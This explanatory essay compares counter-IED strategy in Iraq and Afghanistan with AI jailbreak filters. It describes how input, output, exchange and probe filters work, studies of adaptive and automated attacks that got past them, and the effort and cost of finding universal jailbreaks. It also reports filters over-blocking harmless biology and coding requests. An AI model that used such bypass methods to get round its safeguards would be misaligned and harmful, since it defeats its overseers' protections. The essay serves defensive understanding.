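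However, the early results were not encouraging. American forces killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaida in Iraq, in June 2006. Brookings' *Why killing enemy leaders rarely works* reports that weekly attacks on coalition forces rose from 950 just before his death to 1,400 three months later. His death may not have caused the increase, because bomb attacks were becoming more frequent throughout that year, but it did not reverse the trend.

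### Why Afghanistan turned out differently

The same methods did not produce a comparable fall in Afghanistan. The House Armed Services Committee found in 2008 that bomb attacks there were becoming more frequent and more lethal, although they were still far fewer than in Iraq at its worst. CSIS figures show that by 2010 they were wounding many times more American soldiers.

Seizures did not create an obvious shortage either. The records that Trebbi and colleagues analysed contain five or six bombs already in position for every store discovered. By Shell's account, bombs became cheaper over the two wars, although supply controls should make them more expensive. The controls did not stop people making bombs, though they may have slowed the fall in price or forced bomb makers to use worse ingredients.

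Afghanistan is an imperfect test of the policy. Troop numbers also grew, and bombings might have risen even faster without the raids. Insurgents did not change sides on the scale of the Awakening in Iraq, and coalition troops could not easily raid the fighters who wintered in Pakistan.

Local support could still greatly help individual units. Tranchemontagne quotes a handwritten sign at a Marine outpost that attributed 80 per cent of the unit's bomb finds to tips from local people. The sign ranked the Afghan people as the best counter to bombs, followed by Afghan forces, and then metal detectors, dogs and aircraft. Its author credited the tips both to the respect the Marines showed and to locals having seen them "ruthlessly close with and destroy the enemy". The 80 per cent figure may have been a guess. But people who report a bomb may also know who planted it, so good relations with them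 would help both clearance and arrests.

### What happened after leaders were removed

The best-known evidence against targeting leaders is a military analysis from Baghdad, which Cockburn describes in *‘Targeted Killings’ Are a Drug Dealer’s Best Friend* (The Nation, 2015). In 2007, the analyst Rex Rivolo joined an intelligence cell attached to the headquarters of General Ray Odierno, the operational commander in Iraq. He listed 200 local insurgent leaders whom American forces had killed or captured between June and October, then examined attacks around each leader's base over the following 30 days. Attacks rose by 40 per cent within three kilometres of the base and by 20 per cent within five. Rivolo told Odierno that the strategy was counterproductive.

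Cockburn's explanation is that new leaders took over at once and were usually younger, more aggressive and keen to prove themselves. This is plausible, but the figures alone cannot distinguish it from revenge by the dead leader's followers or a contest between rivals for the vacant position.

The increase was also very local. The five-kilometre circle includes the three-kilometre one, so the 20 per cent rise in the larger circle partly reflects the 40 per cent rise in the smaller. If attacks had previously been spread evenly over the area, these figures would mean a rise of only about 9 per cent in the ring between the two circles. If half of the attacks had been in the inner circle, attacks in the ring would not have risen at all. Some of the 40 per cent rise could then be attacks that would otherwise have happened a little further away.

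A more serious problem is that Cockburn mentions no comparison group. American forces did not choose their targets at random. They may have caught more leaders in places where they had just launched an offensive, which would also have given insurgents more troops to attack. In that case, attacks would have risen even if the leaders had escaped. There are still reasons to take the result seriously. Violence in Iraq was falling sharply during those months, so a local increase went against the trend. And if raids tended to follow a burst of attacks, we would expect attacks to drop back afterwards rather than rise.

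Rivolo also came to Baghdad with a theory from the 1990s, when he had concluded that removing the heads of Colombian drug cartels lowered the street price of cocaine because smaller groups took over and competed. That experience may have helped him recognise a real pattern, or made him too ready to see one.

The analysis is secret, so other researchers cannot check it, and Cockburn's descriptions of it differ. In 2015 he wrote of 200 leaders killed or captured, but *No More Mr. Nice Iranian Guy* (Cockburn, 2026) describes the sample as "several hundred killings". The difference matters because a captured leader can identify other members of the network, while a dead one may inspire revenge.

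*The wane of command* (Rigterink, 2021), a study of drone strikes in Pakistan, has a much better design than Rivolo's analysis. It compared what armed groups did after a strike killed their leader with what they did after a strike aimed at their leader missed. Political Science Now's *Drone strikes targeting terrorist leaders could increase terrorism* reports that 137 of about 379 strikes between 2004 and 2015 targeted an individual leader, and that whether a strike hit or missed appeared to be essentially random. If so, the groups whose leaders survived show roughly what the other groups would have done if their leaders had lived. Because both sets of groups had a leader attacked, the comparison avoids the main weakness of Rivolo's analysis.

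Rigterink found that groups carried out more attacks after a hit than after a miss. The difference was statistically significant in three of the following six months, ranging from 47.7 to 70.3 per cent in those months. One possible reason is that leaders restrain their members as well as direct them. The result is consistent with Rivolo's, but it concerns armed groups in Pakistan and all their attacks, not bomb cells in Iraq. It also provides little evidence about what happens after six months.

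Other researchers are more favourable to the policy. Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work* (2012) argues that scholars dismissed the removal of leaders too soon, and that in numerous cases it was vital to defeating a militant group. One example is Peru, where the capture of Abimael Guzmán in 1992 crippled the Shining Path. Wilner's *Targeted Killings in Afghanistan* (2010) studied four killings of Taliban leaders and found that they reduced the group's professionalism, success and morale. Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, but Wilner looked at the quality of attacks, which may fall after a group loses its leader even if the number of attacks rises.

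Johnston's conclusion is compatible with Rigterink's, because a group can become more violent for a few months and still collapse later. The outcome probably depends largely on the kind of group. *No Silver Bullets* discusses research by the political scientist Jenna Jordan on more than 1,000 removals of leaders from 180 groups. Jordan argues that groups survive better if they have an established organisation, popular support and an ideology that does not depend on one person. A Pentagon official described the bombers in Iraq to Atkinson as "a loosely knotted web of networks". Such a web has no single leader like Guzmán to capture, although a skilled bomb maker may be harder to replace than a local commander.

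### Force, intensity and choice of target

Most members of a bombing network are not leaders, and troops can also attack its supplies. Braithwaite and Johnson studied this wider range of operations in Iraq between January and June 2005, before attacking the network became the main policy. They used military records of 3,775 bomb explosions and of common coalition operations, including raids, area searches and weapons cache clearances. They tested whether bombs and operations followed each other nearby more often than if the two were unrelated.

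The clearest pattern was that coalition operations followed bombs. What happened after an operation depended on its kind. More bombs tended to follow operations that were more likely to affect bystanders, and fewer tended to follow better-targeted ones that reduced the insurgents' capacity. Braithwaite and Johnson expected this because heavy-handed searches can create sympathy for insurgents, while seizing weapons leaves them with less to fight with. The study shows only the order of events, and troops may have used broad searches mainly where they already expected trouble.

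*Beheading the Hydra* finds that the amount of force also matters. In its data from Iraq, low to moderate violence against insurgents was followed by more insurgent attacks, but the effect weakened and reversed at high levels of violence. The paper suggests that limited violence lets insurgents show their resolve and win support, while very intense violence does too much damage for them to exploit it. If so, a limited campaign could be worse than none. However, if the most intense fighting was mainly in 2007, the surge and the Awakening may also have contributed to the later decline in attacks.

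These studies give more support to seizing weapons and making well-targeted arrests than to killing local leaders. They do not provide a reliable estimate of how many bombs the whole policy prevented.

### Raising the attacker's risk

The best argument for attacking the network is that clearance did little to endanger the bomber. Insurgents lose some cheap materials and a few hours' work when a patrol finds a bomb, whereas an arrest removes a person, and the fear of arrest may make others work more slowly or give up. Metz wanted to make IEDs so risky and expensive that insurgents would turn to something else, though he did not think the military could eliminate them. This was a sensible aim, since the low risk to the bomber was one of the weapon's main attractions, but the 691 killings and captures do not show that he achieved it.

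Critics doubt that the insurgents were short of people. If a new emplacer or commander takes over within days, a raid gains little time, and Rivolo's figures suggest the replacement may be worse. An army lieutenant colonel involved in the campaign also had doubts, asking Atkinson, "Can you kill your way to victory?"

Mistakes also do more harm when troops are searching for people. A clearance team that digs up a tin can loses some time, but someone jailed because of a mistaken identification may lose months or years. The low conviction rates of 2006 may reflect poor evidence against guilty people, as the intelligence official believed, but some of the people the courts released may have been innocent. A fingerprint on a roll of tape could belong to the shopkeeper who sold it.

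Large databases add to the danger of false matches. Comparing 600 prints a month with a million records makes 600 million comparisons. If only one comparison in 100 million produced a false match, there would be six false matches a month. The error rate here is an illustration, and human examiners can reject a poor match, but false matches increase with the number of comparisons, just as false alarms increase with the amount of scrap metal on a road.

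Raids and air strikes could also kill bystanders. The Nation's article on Woodward's claims asserts that American forces were killing many innocent people, but it gives no figures. Besides the harm of the death itself, each killing could turn the victim's relatives and neighbours against the forces that needed their tips.

Finally, arrests did not remove the reasons for the insurgency. The Awakening supports the critics here, because it turned many insurgents into allies through political change, which forensic work could not have done. The handbook partly supports this view, quoting army guidance that attack-the-network activities "never stand alone" and must support the wider campaign. The policy's defenders did not propose to stop clearing roads while they waited for it to work. In the 2007 and 2008 financial years, JIEDDO still allocated 56 per cent of its money to defeating the device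 and 30 per cent to attacking the network. Clearance also helped with the arrests, because a bomb that a patrol recovered intact could give investigators much more to examine than an exploded one.

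## How do jailbreak filters work?

A jailbreak filter can check every request, whereas clearance patrols could not check the route ahead of every convoy. It can also stop an answer halfway through. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early Anthropic system with one filter for the user's input and another for the model's output.

### One request from start to finish

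Suppose a user asks for help purifying a restricted chemical. The input filter reads the whole request and scores how likely it is to be harmful. If the score is above a threshold, the system blocks the request before the model answers. Otherwise the model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token, the output filter estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a second threshold.

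Chatbots normally show text as the model writes it, and users would notice the delay if the system waited to check the finished answer. But the system can't take back text the user has already read. In one of Anthropic's tests, a software error let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer, which is enough for a paragraph of instructions.

An output filter that sees only the answer can also miss harmful content disguised by code words. If a user tells the model to refer to chemicals as food flavourings, the answer may look like a recipe. Sharma and colleagues trained the input filter to block requests that set up such code words. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced both filters with a single "exchange" filter, which reads the answer together with the question.

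A filter can pass a flagged request to a weaker model, so the user still gets an answer but no more help than that model can give. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released that September, most of the company's products pass flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. In cybersecurity tests, the filters fired so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost the same as Opus 4.8.

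The user also learns that the filter fired. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to make an exception for people who seemed to be developing advanced AI models, giving them worse answers without telling them. A backlash ended the plan after about a day, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic explained in its apology, quoted in Willison (2026), that a visible filter has to be robust because users can probe it, whereas it could target an invisible one more narrowly. Secrecy helped the defenders in Washburn's clearance game for much the same reason, but Anthropic was also hiding its filter from paying customers.

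### Refusal training changes the model itself

The model may still refuse a request that passes the input filter. Refusal training adjusts the model's internal settings so that it is more likely to refuse harmful requests, whereas a filter leaves the model unchanged.

Refusal training needs no second program to run alongside the model, and it allows a more flexible response than a block. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to refuse harmful requests or respond to them safely. But the same model has to spot tricks and follow the user's instructions, which a jailbreaker can exploit. A filter has only one task, and the developer can replace it without retraining the model. After the US government's order of June 2026, Anthropic trained a new filter against the reported jailbreak in less than three weeks. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the new filter also flagged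 harmless coding requests more often.

Sharma and colleagues compared the two defences on a random sample of prompts that people had used to attack the filtered system. The attack success rate was about 16 per cent for a model without refusal training and 14 per cent for one with it. Adding an input filter cut the rate to 2 per cent, and adding an output filter as well cut it to 0.5 per cent. The 16 per cent figure is low because many of the attackers had reworded their questions so much that even an unprotected model gave no harmful answer.

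Refusal training did very little on these prompts. It probably does more against ordinary users who ask directly for something harmful, since skilled attackers had little reason to send such requests. It may have improved since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

### From written rules to a trained filter

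The "constitution" in the name of Anthropic's filters is a list of rules in plain language. The rules describe harmless topics, such as high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, as well as harmful ones, such as acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic turns the rules into a filter in several steps:

1. A language model without refusal training writes questions on each topic, then both harmful and harmless answers to them.
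2. Another model removes any refusals that have slipped in.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, rephrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
4. Anthropic adds ordinary harmless requests and answers, which it collects from contractors.
5. The company trains a language model on all these labelled examples to predict which are harmful.

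Filters trained on more examples, and on more ways of disguising them, blocked more jailbreaks at the same false positive rate. Larger filters also did better, though they took more compute to run.

Because the examples come from the rules, Anthropic can correct a filter by rewriting the rules and retraining it. It did this with Fable 5, which launched with almost all biology questions blocked. A reporter for Understanding AI set off the filter by asking "What is protein?" In the following weeks, Anthropic described the harmless uses of biology in more detail, generated new examples and retrained the filter. In Anthropic's tests, this reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 per cent, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

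The company checked that the new filter "would still generally trigger" on harmful requests and on research that could be used for good or harm, but it did not publish what share of these the old and new filters caught. The improvement may therefore come partly from the new filter being better at telling requests apart and partly from it letting more requests of every kind through.

A developer can also skip the training and have a general-purpose model read the rules each time it checks a request. Changes to the rules can then take effect at once, but the checks can be slow and expensive. OpenAI, which offers a model for this called gpt-oss-safeguard, found that filters trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate.

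### Setting the threshold

A trained filter gives each request a score, and the developer chooses how high a score must be for the filter to block the request. A lower threshold stops more jailbreaks but also more harmless requests. For example, Sharma and colleagues set up Anthropic's first prototype to be as robust as possible, and it refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's public chatbot.

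For the improved version, the researchers tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and chose the one that blocked the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives within limits. On longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots, the filters could raise the refusal rate by no more than half a percentage point. The limit was 5 per cent for single questions from WildChat and for a test designed to provoke needless refusals.

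They then ran a static test of 5,681 jailbreak attempts, which were built around ten questions about chemical weapons and used techniques that did not appear in the filters' training data. The attack success rate was 86 per cent against a model with refusal training alone and less than 5 per cent with the filters on. In a sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The filters also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

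These results are good, but the estimate of extra refusals is rough, because an increase of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations is only 19 refusals. The figure also comes from a version whose rules covered only chemical weapons. A version of the same system that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic.

The jailbreak figure may be slightly too favourable, for a reason that also applied to Dayton's jammers. Sharma and colleagues picked the thresholds that worked best on their collection of jailbreaks, which seems to have included the attempts in the test. The effect is probably small, because they chose only two numbers and based them on thousands of attempts. It matters more that nobody in this test changed an attack after seeing it fail.

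### A cheap check before an expensive one

Adding nearly a quarter to the cost of running a model is expensive for a company with millions of users, and the exchange filter cost half as much again as the older pair. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost with a *cascade*. A cheap filter checks everything and passes anything doubtful to a more accurate one, which then decides whether to block it. The average cost of checking an exchange is:

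cost of first check + share escalated × cost of second check

In the first cascade, the initial filter cost about a third as much per check as the more accurate second filter and escalated about 10 per cent of the traffic. If the second filter costs 1 per check, the average cost is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, and the first filter accounts for 77 per cent of it. Even a free second filter would save less than a quarter of the money, so the first filter had to become cheaper.

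A *linear probe* needs less computation than a separate filter because it reuses work the model has already done. As a model writes, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. In an example with a medium-sized open model, this takes about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate filter. The probe reads the model's activations and not only the text, but it still works as a filter because it never alters the model's answer.

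Training the probe was difficult because each example has a single label for the complete exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every token. A harmful answer and a harmless one may start with the same words. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50 per cent score for this shared opening, although there is nothing wrong with it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore made errors count more at some tokens than others:

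weight of token *t* = exp(*z*ₜ) / sum of exp(*z*) over all tokens

Here *z* is the probe's average raw score over the last 16 tokens, where higher means more harmful. If the scores at three points in an answer are −4, 0 and 3, the last gets about 95 per cent of the weight and the first less than 0.1 per cent. Rating a harmless opening as harmless then carries almost no penalty, but a confident false alarm carries a large one. Averaging over 16 tokens also stops a single odd word from setting off the filter.

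In the final system, the probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of traffic. The probe itself uses almost no compute, so the formula gives an average of about 0.055, an eighth of the first cascade's 0.43. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction.

In a cascade, the second filter checks only the exchanges that the first one escalates, so it can't catch anything the first one misses. The first filter's threshold therefore has to be low. This is acceptable because a false alarm at that stage uses some extra computing but doesn't inconvenience the user. For escalated exchanges, the system averages the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe. The average was more accurate than either score alone because the probe and the filter tended to make different mistakes. Combining a metal detector with radar reduced false alarms on minefields in a similar way.

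| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two filters | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then filter | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues emphasise that the final system uses 40 times less compute than the exchange filter and refuses 0.05 per cent of traffic, compared with the 0.38 per cent that Sharma and colleagues reported. The table gives a fairer comparison because it includes a version of the older design that Cunningham and colleagues built and tested themselves. The new system uses about 29 times less compute than that version and refuses about a third less traffic. It refuses slightly more than the two intermediate designs, but people paid to break it found fewer serious jailbreaks per attempt.

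If the older pair added about 24 per cent to the cost of running a model, as in 2025, the new system would add less than 1 per cent. Cost would then be little reason to leave traffic unchecked.

### What other filters look for

Fable 5.1 uses the same arrangement against computer crime. A probe screens all traffic and escalates anything that seems to concern cybersecurity to a separate model, which helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic gave extra weight in the training data to long tasks that the model carries out over many steps, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

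Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar two-stage system that OpenAI was using in 2025. Its first filter only identified a conversation's topic, for instance whether it was about biology. A second filter, which used more compute, then examined the conversations on that topic. A topic filter sends harmless conversations about biology, such as homework questions, to the second stage, but it doesn't have to detect the user's intent.

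Google lets its business customers make some of these choices. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* lists fixed filters and filters for common kinds of harm with thresholds that customers can set. A children's homework service and a crime writer's research tool can therefore use different thresholds on the same model. Customers can also use Gemini, Google's language model, to check cases that need more context.

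### Ten harmful requests in a million

False alarms limit how strict any of these filters can be. The following numbers are an illustration. Suppose that 10 out of a million requests are harmful, and that a filter catches 99 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. It catches 9.9 harmful requests on average, or nearly all of them. But 0.1 per cent of the other 999,990 is about 1,000, so the share of flags that are correct is:

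9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

The filter would raise about 100 false alarms for every harmful request it caught, compared with nearly nine for every mine in the Cambodian trial. The ratio is higher because harmful requests, at one in 100,000, are much rarer than mines were in the trial. For half of its flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 100,000.

The table shows what might happen if the developer moved the threshold of the same filter.

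| Threshold (illustration) | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 90% | 0.01% | 100 | 8% |
| Starting point | 99% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| Stricter | 99.9% | 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |

For every million requests, going from the looser setting to the middle one catches about one more harmful request and adds 900 false alarms. Going from the middle setting to the stricter one catches only 0.09 more and adds 9,000 false alarms, or 100,000 for each extra harmful request caught. A developer might accept that many false alarms to stop someone from making a biological weapon, but not to stop a rude joke.

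The real proportion of harmful requests is unknown. Anthropic's 0.05 per cent refusal rate means 500 refusals in a million requests. If only 10 of those million requests were harmful, at least 98 per cent of the refusals would be mistakes, but if several hundred were harmful, most of the refusals could be correct.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as writing ransomware, high-risk work that both attackers and professional testers do, lower-risk work that mostly helps defenders, and plainly harmless tasks such as debugging. It aims to block the first two, but deliberately accepts some false alarms by setting the threshold so that the filter also catches many requests from the third group and a few from the fourth. The company calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. One benefit is that a jailbreak which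 barely gets past the filter is likely to unlock something fairly harmless.

If the developer sends blocked requests to an older model, a user with an innocent question about protein gets a slightly worse answer instead of none. Each false alarm then does less damage, which makes it easier to justify a wide margin that causes more of them.

But false alarms affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. If all 1,000 false alarms in the illustration fell on 5,000 requests from toxicologists, the filter would block a fifth of those requests, and hardly anyone else would notice. In August 2026, even after the 85 per cent reduction, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

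## What happens to filters when attackers adapt?

Anthropic's filters blocked nearly all the attacks on a fixed list, but a determined attacker changes an attack after seeing it fail.

People often confuse three measures of a filter's robustness. The first is the static score, the share of a fixed list of attacks that get through. The second is whether any bypass exists, which a single success proves. The third is the effort needed to find a bypass, in hours, money or attempts. A filter can block nearly every attack on the list and withstand experts for weeks, and still have a bypass. The effort required matters most against people who will give up after an evening. It matters much less once somebody posts a working jailbreak online, because everyone else can then copy it until the developer blocks it.

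### Twelve defences, tested again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They used four kinds of attacker: a program with access to the model's internals, a language model that learned from its own successes and failures, a program that kept revising its best attempts, and people in an online contest. For each defence, they chose the attackers they thought most likely to succeed. They also allowed plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten, not how much effort that would take.

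Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12 defences. One model trained to ignore hostile instructions let through 2 per cent of attacks on a static test and 96 per cent of adaptive attacks. Another model, trained to resist jailbreaks, failed every time under adaptive attack.

The results also varied with the model behind the defence. Against GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, the revising program succeeded in 47 to 81 per cent of cases, depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise those figures, but did not test this.

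Four of the 12 defences were filters. Nasr and colleagues tested them on prompt injection, such as hostile instructions in an email, not on jailbreaks. The table shows the results when the filters protected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant still completed.

| Filter | Static test: attacks that succeed | Adaptive program: attacks that succeed | Median attempts to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
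|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |

PIGuard blocked everything on the static list, but the adaptive program still beat it in 71 per cent of cases. PIGuard also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the assistant could finish. All four filters made the program work longer, and the true increase is somewhat larger than the table shows, because the median leaves out cases where the program never succeeded. Even so, an automated program can easily make 46 attempts.

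A static test can also overstate a filter's effect when the model already resists the attacks. None of the static attacks succeeded against GPT-5 Mini even without a filter, although the adaptive program succeeded against it 75 per cent of the time. A useless filter in front of that model would therefore have got a perfect score on the static test.

These filters only partly resemble the strongest ones in use. Model Armor is a commercial Google product. The other three are small classifiers trained on harmless text and known attacks, so they may have fitted past attacks too closely, as the defender did in Dayton's jamming game. Anthropic's filters are larger, are trained on examples generated from written rules, and read the model's answer as well as the request. The adaptive program also received each filter's confidence score, which a chatbot user never sees. The study is therefore strong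 evidence against relying on a small filter or a static score, but weaker evidence about the best commercial systems. Nasr and colleagues think filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

### Five hundred people and a prize

More than 500 people entered the contest, which had a first prize of $8,000. They did not know which defences they might face. Nasr and colleagues compared the contestants with the adaptive program on 29 combinations of model, defence and task. For each combination, at least one contestant succeeded, while the program succeeded on 69 per cent of the combinations within 800 attempts.

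That comparison favours the people, because many of them could try each combination, while the program had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29 combinations. The best succeeded on 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the program.

Most individual submissions failed. Against PromptGuard, between 1 and 24 per cent succeeded, depending on the model. A low success rate per attempt is quite compatible with a near-certain bypass. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is:

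1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Real attempts are not independent, because people repeat their mistakes and build on what nearly worked, but the same logic applies to any filter that attackers can keep trying to get past.

For five of the six models, submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the rate rose from 9 to 24 per cent. A filter that only blocks things can hardly make attacks easier, so the participants may have improved with practice, or the more skilled ones may have spent more time on the protected version. Either way, the success rate per attempt depends on the attackers as well as the filter.

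### What it costs to beat a strong filter

Anthropic's own tests lasted much longer. In the first, Sharma and colleagues paid participants to attack the very strict prototype. None of them got answers as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than six of the ten forbidden questions.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack its filters in a challenge with eight levels. Four participants passed all eight, but only one found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on every level. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that the filters withstood more than 3,700 hours of human attack with only one fully successful jailbreak. The filters could therefore be bypassed, but the method was very hard to find.

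Cunningham and colleagues later ran similar tests on four systems, including a rebuilt version of the older pair of filters and its replacement. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to at least six of eight questions about weapons of mass destruction, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. A universal jailbreak had to do this for all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks among them |
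|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange filter | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Cascade of two filters | 569,000 | 5 | None |
| Probe, then filter | 198,000 | 1 | None |

The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on only one jailbreak. If the system had been only as robust as the exchange filter, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.75 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and the testers would have found one or none about 48 per cent of the time. Even at the oldest pair's rate, they would have found one or none about 12 per cent of the time. Together, the three newer systems had eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest pair's rate. We can reasonably conclude that the newer designs are harder to beat, but we can't rank them against each other. Cunningham and colleagues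 also changed the questions and the rewards between some of the tests.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for the final system. This may be weak evidence that the system is secure. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two filters either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

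The number of hours can also be misread if it is unclear whether it includes people who failed. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total attacking the final system, almost 60 times the 30 hours spent by the person who found the one high-risk jailbreak. The 3,700 hours from the public challenge are also a total, while the 27 and 100 hours in the table cover only the people who succeeded.

UK AISI's figures are also for successful attacks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model, because a publicly known method worked. The later model took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. A novice would probably need far longer.

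This comparison supports the view that stronger safeguards make attacks take more effort, but it covers only two models and one of the most heavily defended subjects. UK AISI usually found it much easier to get round the safeguards on other subjects. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public contest, capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness, and UK AISI attributes most of the rest to how much effort developers put into their defences.

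An attacker who has to disguise everything to get past a filter may get worse advice than one with open access to the model. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a hard science test, on which it normally scored 74 per cent. Its score fell to 32 per cent under one attack and 49 per cent under another, both similar to attacks that had beaten the older filters. But the drop varied a lot between the two attacks, and UK AISI reports that its own jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of an unprotected model.

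### When the attacker is a program

In February 2026, UK AISI reported that a fully automated attacker had found universal jailbreaks for both Anthropic's filters and the input filter that OpenAI used with GPT-5. Each run took hundreds of thousands of attempts and cost about $330 against Anthropic's system and $210 against OpenAI's.

Those prices exclude most of the cost. The institute spent months developing the program, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the result even with the institute's help. The institute's accounts were also exempt from bans, whereas an ordinary account that triggered the filter so often would probably have lost access. For most people, then, the attack costs much more than $330. But the program only has to be developed once, and anyone who already had it could use it on the next filter for much less.

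*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used four families of automated attack to put 7,826 harmful requests to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most of the successes came from programs that kept adapting. Both models would therefore have scored nearly full marks on a test made up only of fixed disguises.

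Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of the attacks in *AI Security Leaderboard*. Their organisation, FAR.AI, collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and experts then assembled another 500. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or computer crime.

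| Model (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the tests. It is a statistical lower bound, so the real cost could be far higher. The gap between the models is large enough to matter because an attacker who fails with one can try another.

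Bypasses could still exist despite the zeros. Even if about 3 in every 1,000 combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about 5 per cent of the time. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so hundreds of thousands of working combinations could remain undiscovered. The experts' failure makes that less likely, because they did far better than chance against the two weaker models. However, Timm and colleagues deliberately excluded programs that adapt to a model's responses, so their test is still static, although unusually large.

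UK AISI had already found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 by other means. It found some for computer crime in every round of testing up to the July launch, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's published account. The testers developed some of these within hours, but they had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning inside information that an ordinary user would not have. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks the institute reported, and the institute expected there would be more.

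OpenAI also used automated attacks to search GPT-5.6 for universal jailbreaks. In its account of the model, it put the effort at more than 700,000 hours of computing on AI chips, or about 80 years on a single chip, and it planned to continue after release. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had also built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which it used to harden GPT-5.6 against prompt injection and considered too effective to release. OpenAI's automated searches may well have removed many weaknesses, but human experts could evidently still find some.

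### Patching after each new attack

A developer that cannot prevent every bypass can try to make each one short-lived. Researchers proposed this approach in 2024 and called it "rapid response". The developer looks for new jailbreaks, generates many variations of each, and retrains the filter to block the whole family. The aim is to do this from only a few examples of an attack, so that the developer can update the filter before many people have used it.

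Developers now work in broadly this way. After the US government's order of June 2026, for example, Anthropic completed its retraining in less than three weeks. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retested it on jailbreaks from earlier rounds and then ran new automated attacks. Repeating the old attacks is a static test, but it is useful for checking that earlier weaknesses have not returned.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks for computer crime, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure the models' own refusals, not the filter. They may also overstate the gain if OpenAI trained Astra on similar attacks.

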